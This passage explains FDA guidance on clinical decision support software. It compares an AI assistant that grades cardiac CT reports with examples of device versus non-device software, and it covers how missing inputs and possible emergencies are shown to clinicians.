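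Two other examples are closer to the Bonn assistant, although US rules don't apply in Germany. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for software that turns a radiologist's findings into a summary with a guideline-based diagnostic recommendation, if a professional reviews it. But it does treat software as a device if the software uses a radiologist's findings to indicate whether a stroke patient should go to a major stroke center. By analogy, grading a CCTA report and listing options for stable pain would probably be regulated less strictly than recommending expedited angiography for acute pain. The developer couldn't avoid the stricter regulation just by having the assistant ask which type of pain the patient has, because the criteria depend on the intended use.

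Software that counts as a device can still be sold legally, but the developer may first need the FDA's clearance or approval. The guidance is not legally binding.

The FDA recommends showing the clinician what is unknown, including missing input values, though it doesn't recommend asking for missing information. A non-blocking flag or a stated assumption would fit this recommendation. The agency also advises putting the information most relevant to the decision first to avoid overload, which is another reason to put a possible emergency above any question.

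Software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers counts as a device even when the decision isn't urgent, though other FDA policies may exempt some of it from enforcement. Covington notes that the 2026 guidance still focuses only on tools for professionals. It therefore provides little detail on assistants for people at home.
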